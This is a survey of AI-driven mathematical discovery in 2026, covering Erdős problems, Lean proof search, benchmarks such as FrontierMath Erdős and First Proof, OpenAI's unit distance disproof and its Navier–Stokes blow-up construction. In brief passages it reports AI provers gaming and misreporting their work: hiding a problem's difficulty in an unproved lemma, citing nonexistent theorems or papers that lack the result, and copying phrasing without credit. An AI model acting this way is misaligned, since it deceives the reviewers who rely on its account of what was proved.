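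Price later solved a more significant problem, Problem 1196, and according to Physics World also did so by prompting a model directly. The problem concerns primitive sets, such as {2, 5, 9, 21}, in which no number divides another. Erdős, Sárközy and Szemerédi measured the size of such a set by adding up 1/(a log a) over its members, and asked whether the total can be much more than 1 when every member is large. Price's solution shows that it can't. Price and Barreto wrote up the result in May 2026 with Tao, Jared Duker Lichtman and others. The same method settled further problems about primitive sets. *LeanMarathon* (2026) describes an automatic system that translated the proofs for Problem 1196 and two of these further problems, 164 and 1217, into Lean.

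### A search that only accepts Lean proofs

Most of the work in the Aletheia study was reading. Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) avoided much of it in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* by having a different Google DeepMind agent write its proofs in Lean. They ran the agent on all 353 statements about Erdős problems that volunteers and researchers had by then written in Lean for a public collection. The agent proved nine of them, or 2.5%.

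Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) point out in *FrontierMath Erdős*, however, that the nine statements belong to only seven problems, because the collection lists parts and variants separately. They count four problems as unambiguously resolved: 26, 125, 152 and 846. A fifth, 741, is also marked "solved" on Bloom's site, although its answer depends on the definition of density.

Problem 125 is a good example of the questions the agent could answer. Let A be the numbers whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1, and B the numbers whose base-4 digits are all 0 or 1. A begins 0, 1, 3, 4, 9 and B begins 0, 1, 4, 5, 16. The question, open since 1996, is whether, for all large N, at least some fixed positive share of the whole numbers up to N can be written as a member of A plus a member of B.

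The answer to the question is no, although there are enough pairs to make a yes plausible. The powers 3⁵ = 243 and 4⁴ = 256 are close together. The largest member of A below 243 is 121, and the largest member of B below 256 is 85. Any sum below 243 is therefore at most 121 + 85 = 206, so every number from 207 to 242 is missing. Powers of 3 and 4 come close to each other infinitely often, and the agent's proof uses these coincidences repeatedly to thin out the sums until the remaining share is as small as one likes.

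The agent did better on conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), a reference work that lists sequences of whole numbers with facts and guesses about them. Gemini translated 492 open conjectures into Lean. To catch bad translations, the agent first had to prove that each formal definition produced the right opening terms. It then proved 44 conjectures that the researchers judged correctly translated and new, a rate of 8.9%. The rate was probably higher because nobody had selected these conjectures for importance and many had presumably received little attention. *OEIS Open* (2026) has since turned the same 492 into a test for comparing models.

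Tsoukalas and colleagues put the cost at a few hundred dollars per solved Erdős problem. This excludes the computing spent on the 344 statements where the agent failed, which they acknowledge was a significant investment. The figure is therefore the cost of solving a problem again when you already know the agent can solve it.

### The simple loop did nearly as well

The full agent used several copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro to edit partial proofs, in which the Lean keyword `sorry` marks each missing piece. These copies could call AlphaProof, the system from the 2024 olympiad, to fill in a piece. Lean cannot give partial credit to an unfinished proof, so a cheaper Gemini model ranked the partial proofs by how promising they looked. The search favoured higher-ranked proofs, much as AlphaEvolve favours programs with high scores.

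The researchers later tried a much simpler agent on the nine statements. In many independent runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro edited a Lean file, read the error messages and tried again. This agent solved all nine. The full agent was two to five times cheaper on Problems 125 and 138, but cost about twice as much on the others.

The comparison covers only statements that the full agent had already proved, so it is not quite fair to either agent. The simple loop might have missed others like them, or solved some of the 344 that the full agent couldn't. Still, it shows that very little machinery is necessary once the language model is good enough. The same loop with smaller Gemini models solved none of the nine, and AlphaProof alone also solved none.

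This last result bears directly on whether discovery needs a broad system, because AlphaProof, a specialised prover, failed on problems that a general-purpose model solved with the help of a proof checker. But AlphaProof was running in a search mode that uses less compute, without the days of training on variants that it had needed for the hardest olympiad problems, so the effort was not comparable. The general-purpose model also had far more mathematics to draw on, and that kind of breadth falls well short of general intelligence.

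Tsoukalas and colleagues read the best unfinished proofs and often found that the agent had moved the whole difficulty into one unproved lemma, which restated the original problem in slightly different words. Telling the agent not to do this didn't help. In other cases the agent left a lemma unproved and called it a known theorem, but no such theorem existed. A reader skimming an informal proof could miss either fault, whereas Lean does not accept a proof as finished if it contains `sorry`, the placeholder for an unproved step.

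### Sixty-eight problems chosen for difficulty

Both DeepMind studies took whatever problems a list contained. For Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős test, Bloom instead picked the problems he considered hardest and most interesting from the 652 still open on his site in August 2026. His minimum standard was that a human solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. This gave 68 conjectures for models to prove or disprove in Lean.

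Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models one attempt at each of 68 conjectures, with at most $300 of computing and 72 hours of working time. The models had no internet access but could search an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the conjectures, or 3%. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

The researchers then made further attempts with Astra, less systematically and often with more money. Across all attempts, Astra solved five of the 68 problems, or 7%.

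| Problem | Conjecture, roughly | Outcome | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sets whose subsets all have different sums can't be much denser than the powers of 2 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405–1,384 |
| 74 | A graph can need infinitely many colours even if all its finite pieces are very nearly two-colourable | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47–271 |
| 126 | If you multiply all the sums of two members of a set, the product has many different prime factors | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154–249 |
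| 548 | A graph with enough edges contains every tree of a given size | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Every fraction from 1 up to 2 occurs as a growth rate in a certain family of graph problems | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Only Problems 74 and 126 count towards the 3%. Astra also disproved Problem 1 in the main run, but the attempt had gone over the spending limit because Epoch's software was calculating its cost at another model's lower prices.

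Problem 1 dates from 1931, when Erdős was 18, and he called it "perhaps my first serious problem". It concerns sets of n whole numbers, none larger than N, in which no two different subsets have the same sum. The powers of 2 have this property, as in {1, 2, 4, 8}, where n = 4 and N = 8. The set {3, 5, 6, 7} lowers N to 7. Erdős conjectured that N is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. The best construction before Astra's brought N down to about 0.22 × 2ⁿ. Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that N can be smaller than any fixed fraction of 2ⁿ when n is large enough, though its proof doesn't show how large n has to be.

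The rates of 2.5% in May and 3% in September represent very different achievements. The May agent attempted a mixture of easy and hard statements, while Astra attempted problems that an expert had chosen for their difficulty and that other people had tried for months to solve with AI without success. The 3% rate may also understate how often Astra found a correct argument, since a model can find one and still fail to write it in Lean, especially if Mathlib lacks the theorems the argument needs.

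The main run cost roughly $20,000 for two solutions, or $10,000 each. The whole effort cost over $220,000 for five solutions, or about $44,000 each. Spending more led to more solutions, but Astra never solved 63 of the conjectures, even though Adamczewski and Bloom ran it two to five times on 56 of them, for a total of 172 attempts.

### Why a right answer shows less than a proof

The original FrontierMath tests require a definite answer, usually a number, which a program can compare with the correct one. In September 2026, Epoch AI declared the hardest level, Tier 4, saturated after GPT-6 Astra scored nearly 98%. The same model scored 3% on FrontierMath Erdős, partly because open problems are harder and partly because the questions take a different form.

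A solver can reach a correct number without knowing why it is correct, by spotting a pattern in small cases or by assuming a convenient lemma that happens to be true. A proof has to cover every case, including those that nobody would think to compute. At the 2024 olympiad, Gemini's guesses included the right answers, but AlphaProof then took days to prove them.

Two other tests, HorizonMath and FrontierMath: Open Problems, use unsolved problems whose answers can still be checked automatically, because each problem asks for an object, such as a graph or a formula, that a program can test. Adamczewski and Bloom argue that most open problems don't ask for such an object. The checks can also be wrong. HorizonMath accepts some formulas because they match a known value to many decimal places, which is strong evidence but not proof. In July 2026, Epoch removed two of its open problems because their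 checking programs were unreliable. Epoch also estimates that the requested object doesn't exist for 10–40% of its open problems, in which case no answer can pass.

### First Proof

Tests can also use problems that somebody has solved without publishing the answer, as First Proof does. Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues published the first ten problems in *First Proof* in February 2026, with the answers encrypted, and released the solutions about a week later. Each problem had a proof of at most five pages.

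The first batch has no official scores because the organisers did not grade the entries. Anyone could take part, and nobody verified for the organisers that the models had worked alone. *Our First Proof submissions* (OpenAI, 2026) describes running an internal model on all ten problems. Some other entries apparently came from long exchanges between a model and mathematicians who checked its work, so it is hard to say whose solutions they were.

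The organisers ran the second batch themselves and describe it in *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026). They tested ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three "harnesses", programs from university teams that call public models repeatedly and combine the results. Each system received ten new problems and had 24 hours, with no further help. Thirty specialists graded the 39 submissions without knowing which system had written them. Two or three specialists read each submission, as for a journal, and it received one of four verdicts: essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions or rejection.

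Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing grade (one of the first two verdicts). According to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, the best system got six or seven basically right. No system made substantial progress on Problem 4, in metric geometry. One system found a new approach to Problem 5, about randomly driven differential equations, that impressed the referees.

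The referees consistently complained that the systems wrote out routine steps in great detail and hurried over the hard ones, sometimes citing "standard arguments" or a paper that didn't contain the result. Three systems solved Problem 2 by adapting a proof that the problem's author had published for a similar question. Several submissions borrowed phrasing from his earlier paper, sometimes line by line, and reused its terminology and labels without citing it. Abouzaid and colleagues remark that a human who did this would be accused of plagiarism.

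A third batch followed in the autumn. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) gives the official results, again out of ten. ProofCouncil, a harness that had also taken part in June, solved nine, a high score on questions of this kind. GPT-6 Astra solved seven and the harness MerLean solved four. Siege, which uses Claude Opus 5.5, solved three and declined to answer five. Humanize, which uses an open-weight model (one that anybody can download), solved none. The problems and most of the systems had changed since June, and with only ten questions, a gap of two could easily be luck.

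These systems may still be unable to solve most of what mathematicians work on. First Proof problems, like olympiad problems, are known to have solutions, and those in the second batch had to fit on eight pages. The second batch was still hard for machines, because the organisers kept only problems that several strong models had failed to solve. The gap between 90% on First Proof and 3% on FrontierMath Erdős probably arises largely because experts had recently answered the First Proof questions but have failed for decades to answer the Erdős ones.

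First Proof also tests only the proving step of research, since the mathematicians had already found the statements worth proving. Abouzaid and colleagues say they have no concrete proposal for measuring whether AI systems can produce interesting conjectures or useful definitions.

### Which problems people try, and which they report

Most reported successes did not come from studies like these. Tao runs a public wiki that records AI contributions to Erdős problems, including partial results and old solutions found in the literature. It is the best record available, but it can't be used to calculate a success rate, because people rarely add problems on which a model made no progress. In a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, which Adamczewski and Bloom quote, Tao said, "Successes are announced and failures are not." Barreto and Price worked through whole batches of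 problems, so even Problem 728 is one success out of an uncertain number of attempts.

A single discovery made without general intelligence would disprove the claim that discovery needs it, even if many failed attempts went unreported. But those failures matter a great deal for judging what a system can usually do, or whether broad systems succeed where narrow ones fail.

A count of claimed solutions is no substitute for a success rate. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) has a table of dozens of papers that credit AI with settling open conjectures, but does not present it as a definitive count of problems solved. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) takes the more promising approach of testing models on conjectures drawn at random from recent papers.

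Neglected problems make the successes look more impressive than they are. A problem may stay open for decades only because nobody has spent much time on it, so its age is a poor guide to its difficulty. Problem 397 was on Bloom's open list until people using AI found a counterexample, but nearly the same question turned out to have appeared in a 2012 selection test for China's olympiad team. Feng and colleagues believe that the right expert could easily have settled any of the problems in their study, except possibly 1051. Solving such problems is still useful because experts are busy.

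Neglect also makes success rates harder to compare over time. The easy problems are solved first, so a later model faces a harder list and can be much better than its predecessor without having a higher success rate. Bloom had this in mind when he chose the 68 problems. He had criticised the use of his whole site as a benchmark because the problems vary widely in difficulty and in how much people have worked on them.

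The subject matter also helps. Erdős worked mostly in number theory, combinatorics and graph theory, where many questions need few definitions and a clever combination of standard tools may be enough to answer them. Quanta Magazine reports that these fields have proved more accessible to language models than others. They are also among the areas where Tsoukalas and colleagues had most of their successes, which they attribute partly to the strength of Mathlib there and partly to problems that break up into manageable pieces. In a field where stating the conjecture takes a hundred pages of definitions, an agent would have to build much of that theory in Lean before it could begin, so a success rate on Erdős problems is weak evidence of how well it would do there.

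## The unit distance conjecture, May 2026

Unlike most of the Erdős problems that models had solved by the spring of 2026, the unit distance problem is neither minor nor neglected. Erdős posed it in 1946, kept returning to it, and eventually offered $500 for a proof or disproof of his conjectured answer. On 16 April 2026 Bloom included it in a list of the top ten Erdős problems, which he made because some people had concluded from the AI solutions that all of Erdős's questions were trivial. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), he recalls that he expected AI to make progress on a couple of the ten eventually, but not one month later.

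### Points one unit apart

The problem is to find the largest number of pairs that can be exactly one unit apart among n points in the plane. Three points can form a unit equilateral triangle, which gives three pairs. Four points can form two such triangles that share a side, which gives five of the six possible pairs. Getting all six is impossible because only two points lie one unit from both ends of the shared side, and they are √3 apart.

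Because two circles of radius 1 cross at most twice, n points have at most a constant multiple of n^(3/2) pairs at distance 1. In 1984 Spencer, Szemerédi and Trotter reduced the exponent to 4/3, and no one has proved a lower one since.

A row of n evenly spaced points gives n − 1 pairs at distance 1, and a square grid gives about 2n. Erdős got more pairs from the grid by choosing a longer distance and then shrinking the grid until that distance equals 1. Suppose the distance is 5. Because 3² + 4² = 5², a point away from the edge has 12 others at that distance, four along its row and column and eight at steps such as (3, 4) and (4, −3). That makes about 6n pairs. The distance √65 gives 16 neighbours, and √1105 gives 32.

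The pattern comes from the prime factorisations 65 = 5 × 13 and 1105 = 5 × 13 × 17. Each new prime that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 doubles the number of neighbours. But it also lengthens the distance, which has to fit inside the grid. The best compromise gives n^(1 + c/log log n) pairs for some constant c. Because log log n grows extremely slowly but without limit, the exponent falls towards 1.

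Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does better, apart from the value of the constant. Most experts believed him, partly because Alon, Bucić and Sauermann had proved that n points have at most about n log n unit distances under most other ways of measuring distance in the plane.

On 20 May, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved the conjecture. For some fixed δ > 0 and infinitely many n, there are sets of n points with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs one unit apart, so the exponent does not approach 1 as n grows.

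### How the construction works

Erdős's grid is easier to generalise if you write the point (a, b) as the complex number a + bi. The prime 5 then splits into mirror-image factors, 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i), and so does 13 = (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i). To get a step of length √65, you pick one factor from each pair and multiply them. For example, (2 + i)(3 + 2i) = 4 + 7i and (2 + i)(3 − 2i) = 8 − i are two different steps. Each prime that splits this way adds a choice between two factors, which is why it doubles the number of neighbours.

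The model replaced the numbers a + bi with larger number fields, which are systems of numbers that contain the fractions and some roots of polynomials. A field's degree is the number of fractions needed to specify one of its members, so the numbers a + bi, with a and b fractions, have degree 2. In a suitable field of degree 2f, a single ordinary prime splits into f mirror-image pairs instead of one pair. A fixed list of t primes then gives 2^(tf) combinations, and moving to a field of higher degree gives more without using larger primes.

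However, the factors in these fields are usually ideals, which are sets of numbers that behave like factors, rather than single numbers. The ideals fall into h classes, where h is the class number. By the pigeonhole principle, at least 2^(tf)/h of the combinations belong to the same class, and the ratio of any two in that class comes from a single number in the field. Dividing that number by its mirror image gives a number of length 1, for example (2 + i)/(2 − i) = (3 + 4i)/5.

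This works only if h is much smaller than 2^(tf), and in most sequences of fields h grows too fast. The model used an infinite class field tower, a sequence of ever larger fields whose class numbers do not grow too fast. Golod and Shafarevich had shown in the 1960s that such towers exist. Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna had later shown how to make chosen primes split completely at every level.

The remaining task is to turn these numbers into a finite set of points. An ordinary cube shows how extra dimensions can help. You can draw it flat so that all 12 edges have length 1 and its 8 corners land in different places. A k-dimensional cube drawn this way gives n = 2^k points, each with k neighbours at distance 1, so the number of neighbours per point grows like log n. The model's construction also starts with points in many dimensions and flattens them, but each point has far more neighbours.

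The extra dimensions come from the field. Each number in it has several versions, which you get by swapping roots, as 1 + √2 becomes 1 − √2. The numbers crowd together if you plot only one version, but form a well-spaced lattice if you use all f complex versions as coordinates. The steps of length 1 found earlier have length 1 in every version, so they link many lattice points inside a region of fixed radius. Keeping only the first coordinate sends the points to different places in the plane, with linked points one unit apart.

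Both the number of points, n, and the average number of neighbours now grow exponentially with f. If, for example, n is at most 1000^f and the points have at least 2^f neighbours on average, then that average is at least n^0.1. The actual exponent is far smaller, but any fixed positive exponent refutes the conjecture.

### Why nobody had found it

Number theory had been part of the problem since Erdős's grid, and a few people had considered other number fields. In his contribution to the remarks by Alon and colleagues, Will Sawin explains that most people would generalise the grid by choosing one field and taking more and more of its points. For any fixed field of the right kind, this only gives Erdős's bound again. Someone who tried a few fields would conclude that the choice of field doesn't matter, and would have no reason to try a sequence of them.

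Jacob Tsimerman had briefly looked for a counterexample using a varying family of fields, but he kept their degree bounded. He had thought of letting the degree grow, which he calls "a very scary dynamic" that often doesn't work out. One has to decide how large to make the primes and the region, and how much splitting to demand, with little intuition to help.

### How OpenAI obtained and checked the proof

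OpenAI describes the model as a new general-purpose reasoning model. The company says it did not train the model specifically for mathematics, give it a system for searching through proof strategies, or aim it at this problem. It ran the model on a collection of Erdős problems that included this one. Outsiders can't check this description, and OpenAI's announcement doesn't include how much mathematics was in the training.

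OpenAI's *Planar Point Sets with Many Unit Distances* gives the fullest account of the procedure. An AI system wrote the prompt, which defines the problem, asks for a complete resolution, rules out partial progress, and states what a proof and a disproof would each have to establish. The prompt doesn't suggest a method or hint at which answer is right. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* calls this "a straightforward query to a chatbot". That is a fair description of the prompt, but the public had no access to this chatbot.

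People examined the model's answer closely only after AI graders had reported high confidence that it was correct. According to Sawin (2026), in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem*, Lijie Chen ran the model, and Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney checked the proof. (Sellke and Sawhney had also run the October 2025 literature search that Kevin Weil misdescribed.) They then sent a draft to outside experts. People reorganised the proof and added references for publication, but the paper also prints the model's original answer in full, so readers can see that the whole argument was there before the editing.

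People chose the problems, and the AI graders picked out this answer for them to read. OpenAI later measured how often its models solve this problem with different amounts of test-time compute, but it did not announce how many other problems were in the collection or how many the model got wrong. Melanie Matchett Wood, one of the outside experts, warns that readers who don't know about AI's many false proofs can easily draw the wrong conclusions from a success like this.

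OpenAI's account of the checking doesn't mention Lean. A week later Logical Intelligence claimed that its Aleph Prover had translated the disproof into Lean (*Formalized Planar Unit Problem Disprove*, 2026). But in June a public list of Lean challenges that includes Morrison's *Erdős's unit-distance conjecture is false* still marked the full statement as "Not yet solved". *The uniform-constant Erdős unit-distance conjecture is false* describes a complete Lean proof of a weaker result, based on a one-page argument by Levent Alpöge. The weaker result refutes the exact bound that Erdős proposed in 1946 but doesn't give a fixed δ. For the stronger theorem, the best evidence is that several specialists read a short proof and rewrote it themselves.

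### What the nine mathematicians thought

OpenAI gave nine mathematicians early access, and they published a simplified proof with individual comments the day of the announcement. Timothy Gowers wrote that he would have recommended the paper "without any hesitation" to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's most selective journals. He added that no earlier AI proof had come close to that standard. Tsimerman said he would accept it for any journal. (According to Quanta Magazine, on the day he received the Fields Medal in July, he announced that he was joining OpenAI.) Daniel Litt called it the first result by an autonomous AI that he found exciting in itself.

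Gowers had at first misheard the news and thought the model had proved Erdős's conjecture. He spent an evening wondering whether mathematicians would soon be obsolete, and was relieved the next morning to learn that the model had disproved it. He thought a proof would probably have needed a major new idea, whereas a machine might find a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky, though he doesn't claim that this is what happened.

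Bloom's surprise also faded a little when he heard that the result was a counterexample, and again when he saw that it generalised Erdős's own construction. He gives a "moderated yes" to whether the result improves our understanding of discrete geometry. It shows that number theory is more relevant to the field than people suspected, but it provides none of the new geometric tools that a proof of the conjecture would probably have required.

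Wood thinks the nine authors could have found the counterexample themselves if somebody had assembled them a month earlier and told them to look for one, though she adds that nobody had any reason to do so. Her judgement is hard to test because she made it after reading the solution, and Tsimerman warns that people are always tempted to call a finished proof obvious.

### Better bounds and a second conjecture

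People improved the proof almost at once. The model had used several primes and towers built from extensions of degree 3. Sawin noticed that a single prime is enough, and Victor Wang suggested using extensions of degree 2 instead. In the simplified version, 101 is the only prime used for splitting. *Erdős unit distance exponent*, an online table, lists the bounds that followed.

| Result | Exponent of n |
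|---|---|
| OpenAI's model | More than 1, value not calculated |
| Alon and colleagues, simplified proof | 1 + 6.24 × 10⁻³⁸ |
| Sawin | 1.014114 |
| Eric Naslund, with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro (unverified in June) | 1.03583 |
| Most that this method could give, according to Sawin | About 1.243 |
| Best proved upper bound | 1.333… |

Sawin's improvement already existed in outline when OpenAI made its announcement. It is much larger than the bound from the simplified proof, but even n^0.014 doesn't reach 10 until n is about 10⁷¹. Nobody could draw a set of that many points or count its unit distances by computer.

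The most important sequel concerns a different conjecture of Erdős, the sum-product conjecture. It is about how many different sums and products can be made from two members of a set of numbers, where a number can be paired with itself. The set {1, 2, 3, 4} has seven sums and nine products, while {1, 2, 4, 8} has ten sums and seven products. The conjecture is that for a large set, at least one of the two counts must be close to the square of the set's size.

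By the end of May, Bloom, Sawin and colleagues (2026), in *The sum-product conjecture is false for real numbers*, had constructed sets of real numbers for which both counts are smaller than that by a fixed power. They started from a known example that multiplies a short geometric progression by an interval of whole numbers, which reduces the counts by only a logarithmic factor. They increased the reduction to a power by replacing both parts with high-dimensional versions from number fields whose degree grows with the set. The original question about whole numbers remains open.

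Bloom and colleagues say OpenAI's result inspired them to try fields of large degree. They used GPT-5.5 Pro as a sounding board and adopted a short lemma it suggested, but describe the proof as almost entirely human. *The sum-product conjecture holds for fixed-field lattice product constructions* (Lemley and Chew, October 2026) proves that the same kind of construction can't work inside any one fixed field, so the growing degree is essential here too.

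### New idea or known tools

The nine mathematicians' comments support both the view that the model had a new idea and the view that it took well-known tools into a field where nobody had applied them persistently. The title of Understanding AI's article, *OpenAI’s math breakthrough played to AI’s strengths*, is closer to the second view.

There is plenty of evidence that the tools were already known. Ellenberg and Venkatesh had used a similar pigeonhole argument to study class groups, and coding theorists had built lattices from class field towers. The model's answer describes its central method as "a standard form of the Golod-Shafarevich argument". It doesn't cite the closest earlier papers, which Wood thinks a human author would have had to do. According to Bloom, a person would have needed a lot of time for the problem, a serious wish to disprove the conjecture, a belief that other number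 fields could help, and enough class field theory to complete the argument. Few people met all four conditions, but none requires a new concept.

Gowers suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by the length of the shortest series of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. For the unit distance proof, the hints might be to look for a counterexample, to generalise Erdős's grid, and to let the degree of the field grow while the primes stay small. He guesses that this series is fairly short, and that Guth and Katz's solution of a related problem about distinct distances would need a longer one.

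A later experiment also suggests that other systems could have found the idea. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) reports that a many-agent system using Gemini 3.1 Pro, without internet access, arrived at the same central approach after 15 rounds. But the system's developers already knew a counterexample existed, so this was not a blind test.

The last of Gowers's hints is the best evidence for a new idea. Nothing in the borrowed tools suggests using fields of growing degree for points in a plane, and Sawin's analysis shows that the natural first attempts lead away from that approach. The model's published reasoning also doesn't look like blind trial and error. Arul Shankar, another of the nine, reports that the model ran quickly through ideas from many areas, mostly in search of a counterexample, then worked methodically once it reached the crucial idea. He credits it with "original ingenious ideas".

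The two descriptions are compatible. The proof combines old tools in a new way, as does much good human mathematics. The sum-product disproof combines a known example, known towers and a strategy borrowed from an AI, and its four authors still discovered something. Litt compares the model's proof to Dvir's solution of the finite field Kakeya problem and Huang's proof of the sensitivity conjecture, two admired results with short, clever proofs. A definition of discovery that excludes recombination would exclude a lot of what mathematicians publish and win prizes for.

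Defenders of the claim that discovery needs general intelligence also can't dismiss this result as brute force, as they might the Robbins and Pythagorean triples results. The sets of points involved are far too large for a computer to have found it by generating and scoring them. Defenders could still say that the result involved no theory-building. Golod and Shafarevich developed a method that later mathematicians could use on problems the two had never considered, and the model used it on this one. Gowers expects AI to become good at building theories and asking interesting questions soon, but the prompt for this problem asked only for a proof or a disproof.

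## Navier–Stokes and the mass release of proofs, autumn 2026

In September 2026 OpenAI said that about 10,000 agents, running on another unreleased model, had proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe moving fluids, can break down. This problem is far better known than the unit distance problem. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes the model as "significantly more capable than GPT‑6 Astra". In October the company published hundreds of further manuscripts by the same model.

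The Navier–Stokes problem is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for each in 2000, and mathematicians had solved only one before. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, the proof is by a significant margin the most important that an AI model has found, if it survives further scrutiny.

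### What the Clay Institute asks

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid, treating it as a continuous substance instead of a crowd of molecules. In the usual notation they are

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = ν∆u − ∇p + f, with ∇·u = 0.

Here u is the velocity of the fluid at each place and time, p is the pressure, ν is the viscosity (the fluid's internal friction) and f is any outside force, such as a propeller. The left side is the acceleration of a small parcel of fluid. On the right, viscosity evens out differences in velocity, and pressure pushes fluid from high-pressure regions to low-pressure ones. The second equation means that the fluid cannot be compressed, so squeezing it in one direction makes it stretch in another. Most of the difficulty comes from the term (u·∇)u, which multiplies the velocity by its own variation from place to place, so fast motion can produce faster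 motion.

In 1934 Jean Leray proved that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations always exist in a generalised sense that allows rough spots. He couldn't show that a flow that starts smooth, with no jumps or sharp corners, stays smooth. It might instead "blow up", meaning that its speed somewhere grows without limit in a finite time. A real fluid can't do this, so the equations would stop describing a real fluid at a blow-up.

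Charles Fefferman of Princeton wrote the official problem statement. It lists four alternatives, and a proof of any one of them counts as a solution.

| Alternative | Where the fluid is | Outside force | What one has to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Unlimited space | None | Every smooth start gives a flow that stays smooth for ever |
| B | A periodic box | None | The same |
| C | Unlimited space | Any smooth force | For some smooth start and force, no such flow exists |
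| D | A periodic box | Any smooth force | The same as C |

(In a periodic box, fluid that leaves through one face comes back in through the opposite one.)

A and C could both be true, because A is about fluids with no external force, while C allows one. OpenAI claims to have proved C and D. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes Proof* that many experts saw the force as a loophole in the problem's wording. Fefferman himself left that loophole open, though, and told Quanta Magazine that he was thrilled with the solution.

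The theorem in OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* (2026) fits alternative C closely. The fluid starts at rest, and the force is smooth and is zero outside a bounded region and a limited period. The velocity becomes unbounded at time 1, although the total kinetic energy stays below a fixed limit. No smooth, finite-energy flow with the same start and the same force can last for ever, because any two such flows must agree for as long as both exist, so it would have to match OpenAI's until the blowup. The construction works for every positive viscosity, because rescaling distances and speeds turns a solution for one viscosity into a solution for another.

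### A vortex that shrinks and speeds up

Blow-up is easy to arrange if any outside force is allowed. For any incompressible flow, one can calculate the force f that would produce it under the equations. But if the flow becomes infinite, the force usually does too.

A simpler equation shows how to avoid this. Suppose a number v changes with time according to v′ = v² + f, where f is the force. The function v = 1/(1 − t) becomes infinite at t = 1, and its rate of change is 1/(1 − t)², which equals v². So f can be zero, because the nonlinear term v² supplies all the acceleration. If the equation were just v′ = f, the same v would need a force that also became infinite. OpenAI's proof is meant to produce a similar effect in a fluid. The separate terms of the equations become infinite, but they cancel so precisely that the remaining force is smooth.

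The flow is a vortex around a vertical axis. In its core, fluid spirals inwards and escapes upwards and downwards along the axis. Without viscosity, the fluid's distance from the axis times its speed around the axis would stay constant, so halving the distance would double the speed, just as a skater spins faster when she pulls in her arms. Viscosity removes some of this added speed, but the inflow keeps restoring it.

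The dimensions of the core change roughly as follows, where τ is the time left before the blow-up and h is a fixed number between 0 and 1/100.

- Its radius shrinks like τ^(1/2).
- Its height shrinks like τ^(1/2 − h).
- Its top speed grows like τ^(−1/2 − h).

The core's energy is proportional to its volume times the square of its speed. The volume is proportional to radius × radius × height, or τ^(3/2 − h), and the square of the speed is proportional to τ^(−1 − 2h). Their product is τ^(1/2 − 3h), which shrinks to zero as the remaining time τ does. If h = 0.005 and τ falls by a factor of a million, the radius shrinks by a factor of 1,000 and the speed grows by a factor of about 1,070, but the core's energy falls by a factor of about 800. The energy stays finite because the volume shrinks faster than the square of the speed grows.

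OpenAI compares the core to spaghetti because its height shrinks more slowly than its radius. The difference is so small that, by these formulas, the core becomes ten times more slender only after the remaining time has fallen by a factor of more than 10¹⁰⁰.

The hard part of the construction is the ring-shaped region around the core. Far from the axis, the fluid circles gently without any outside force. But where this outer flow meets the core, the momentum doesn't balance, and the force needed to make up the difference would become infinite. The proof adds small ripples, or pulses, in the ring so that the fluid's own motion supplies the missing momentum.

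A ripple can carry momentum even if its average velocity is zero. Suppose half the fluid in it moves outwards at speed 1 and circles 1 faster than average, while the other half moves inwards at speed 1 and circles 1 slower than average. Both velocities in the ripple average to zero. Spin transport depends on the product of the two velocities, which is 1 × 1 = 1 for the first half and (−1) × (−1) = 1 for the second, so both halves move spin outwards. The proof has to balance spin and vertical momentum together, so it uses two families of pulses that carry them in different proportions.

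The outside force does little more than start each pulse with an exponentially small push. The pulse then grows by drawing energy from the vortex, where neighbouring layers of fluid move at different speeds. This difference in speeds also gradually stretches the pulse into a finer pattern, on which viscosity acts more strongly. Eventually viscosity drains energy faster than the vortex supplies it, and the pulse dies away. New pulses follow on ever smaller scales as the blow-up approaches. Further corrections remove the remaining imbalance until the leftover force and all its derivatives are smooth at time 1.

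The written proof is 165 pages long, and GPT-6 Astra produced a Lean version of it. The paper and the Lean code don't match exactly, but the Lean check was the main reason mathematicians took the announcement seriously on the first day.

### The people who had prepared the ground

Diego Córdoba of the Institute for Mathematical Sciences in Madrid told Quanta Magazine, "Ten years ago, nobody believed there was a singularity for Navier-Stokes." A singularity is a point where a flow blows up. Opinion began to change with work on the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity. In 2013 Thomas Hou and Guo Luo simulated a fluid in a cylinder whose top and bottom halves spin in opposite directions, and found what looked like a blow-up at the wall. The proof of this blow-up used a computer to bound every error that the simulation could have made. Similar methods then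 came to dominate research on both sets of equations.

The cylinder's wall was a limitation because the Clay problem has no walls. Fefferman told Quanta Magazine that a singularity may come from the fluid's interaction with a boundary, but "without a boundary it's the fluid doing the crazy stuff."

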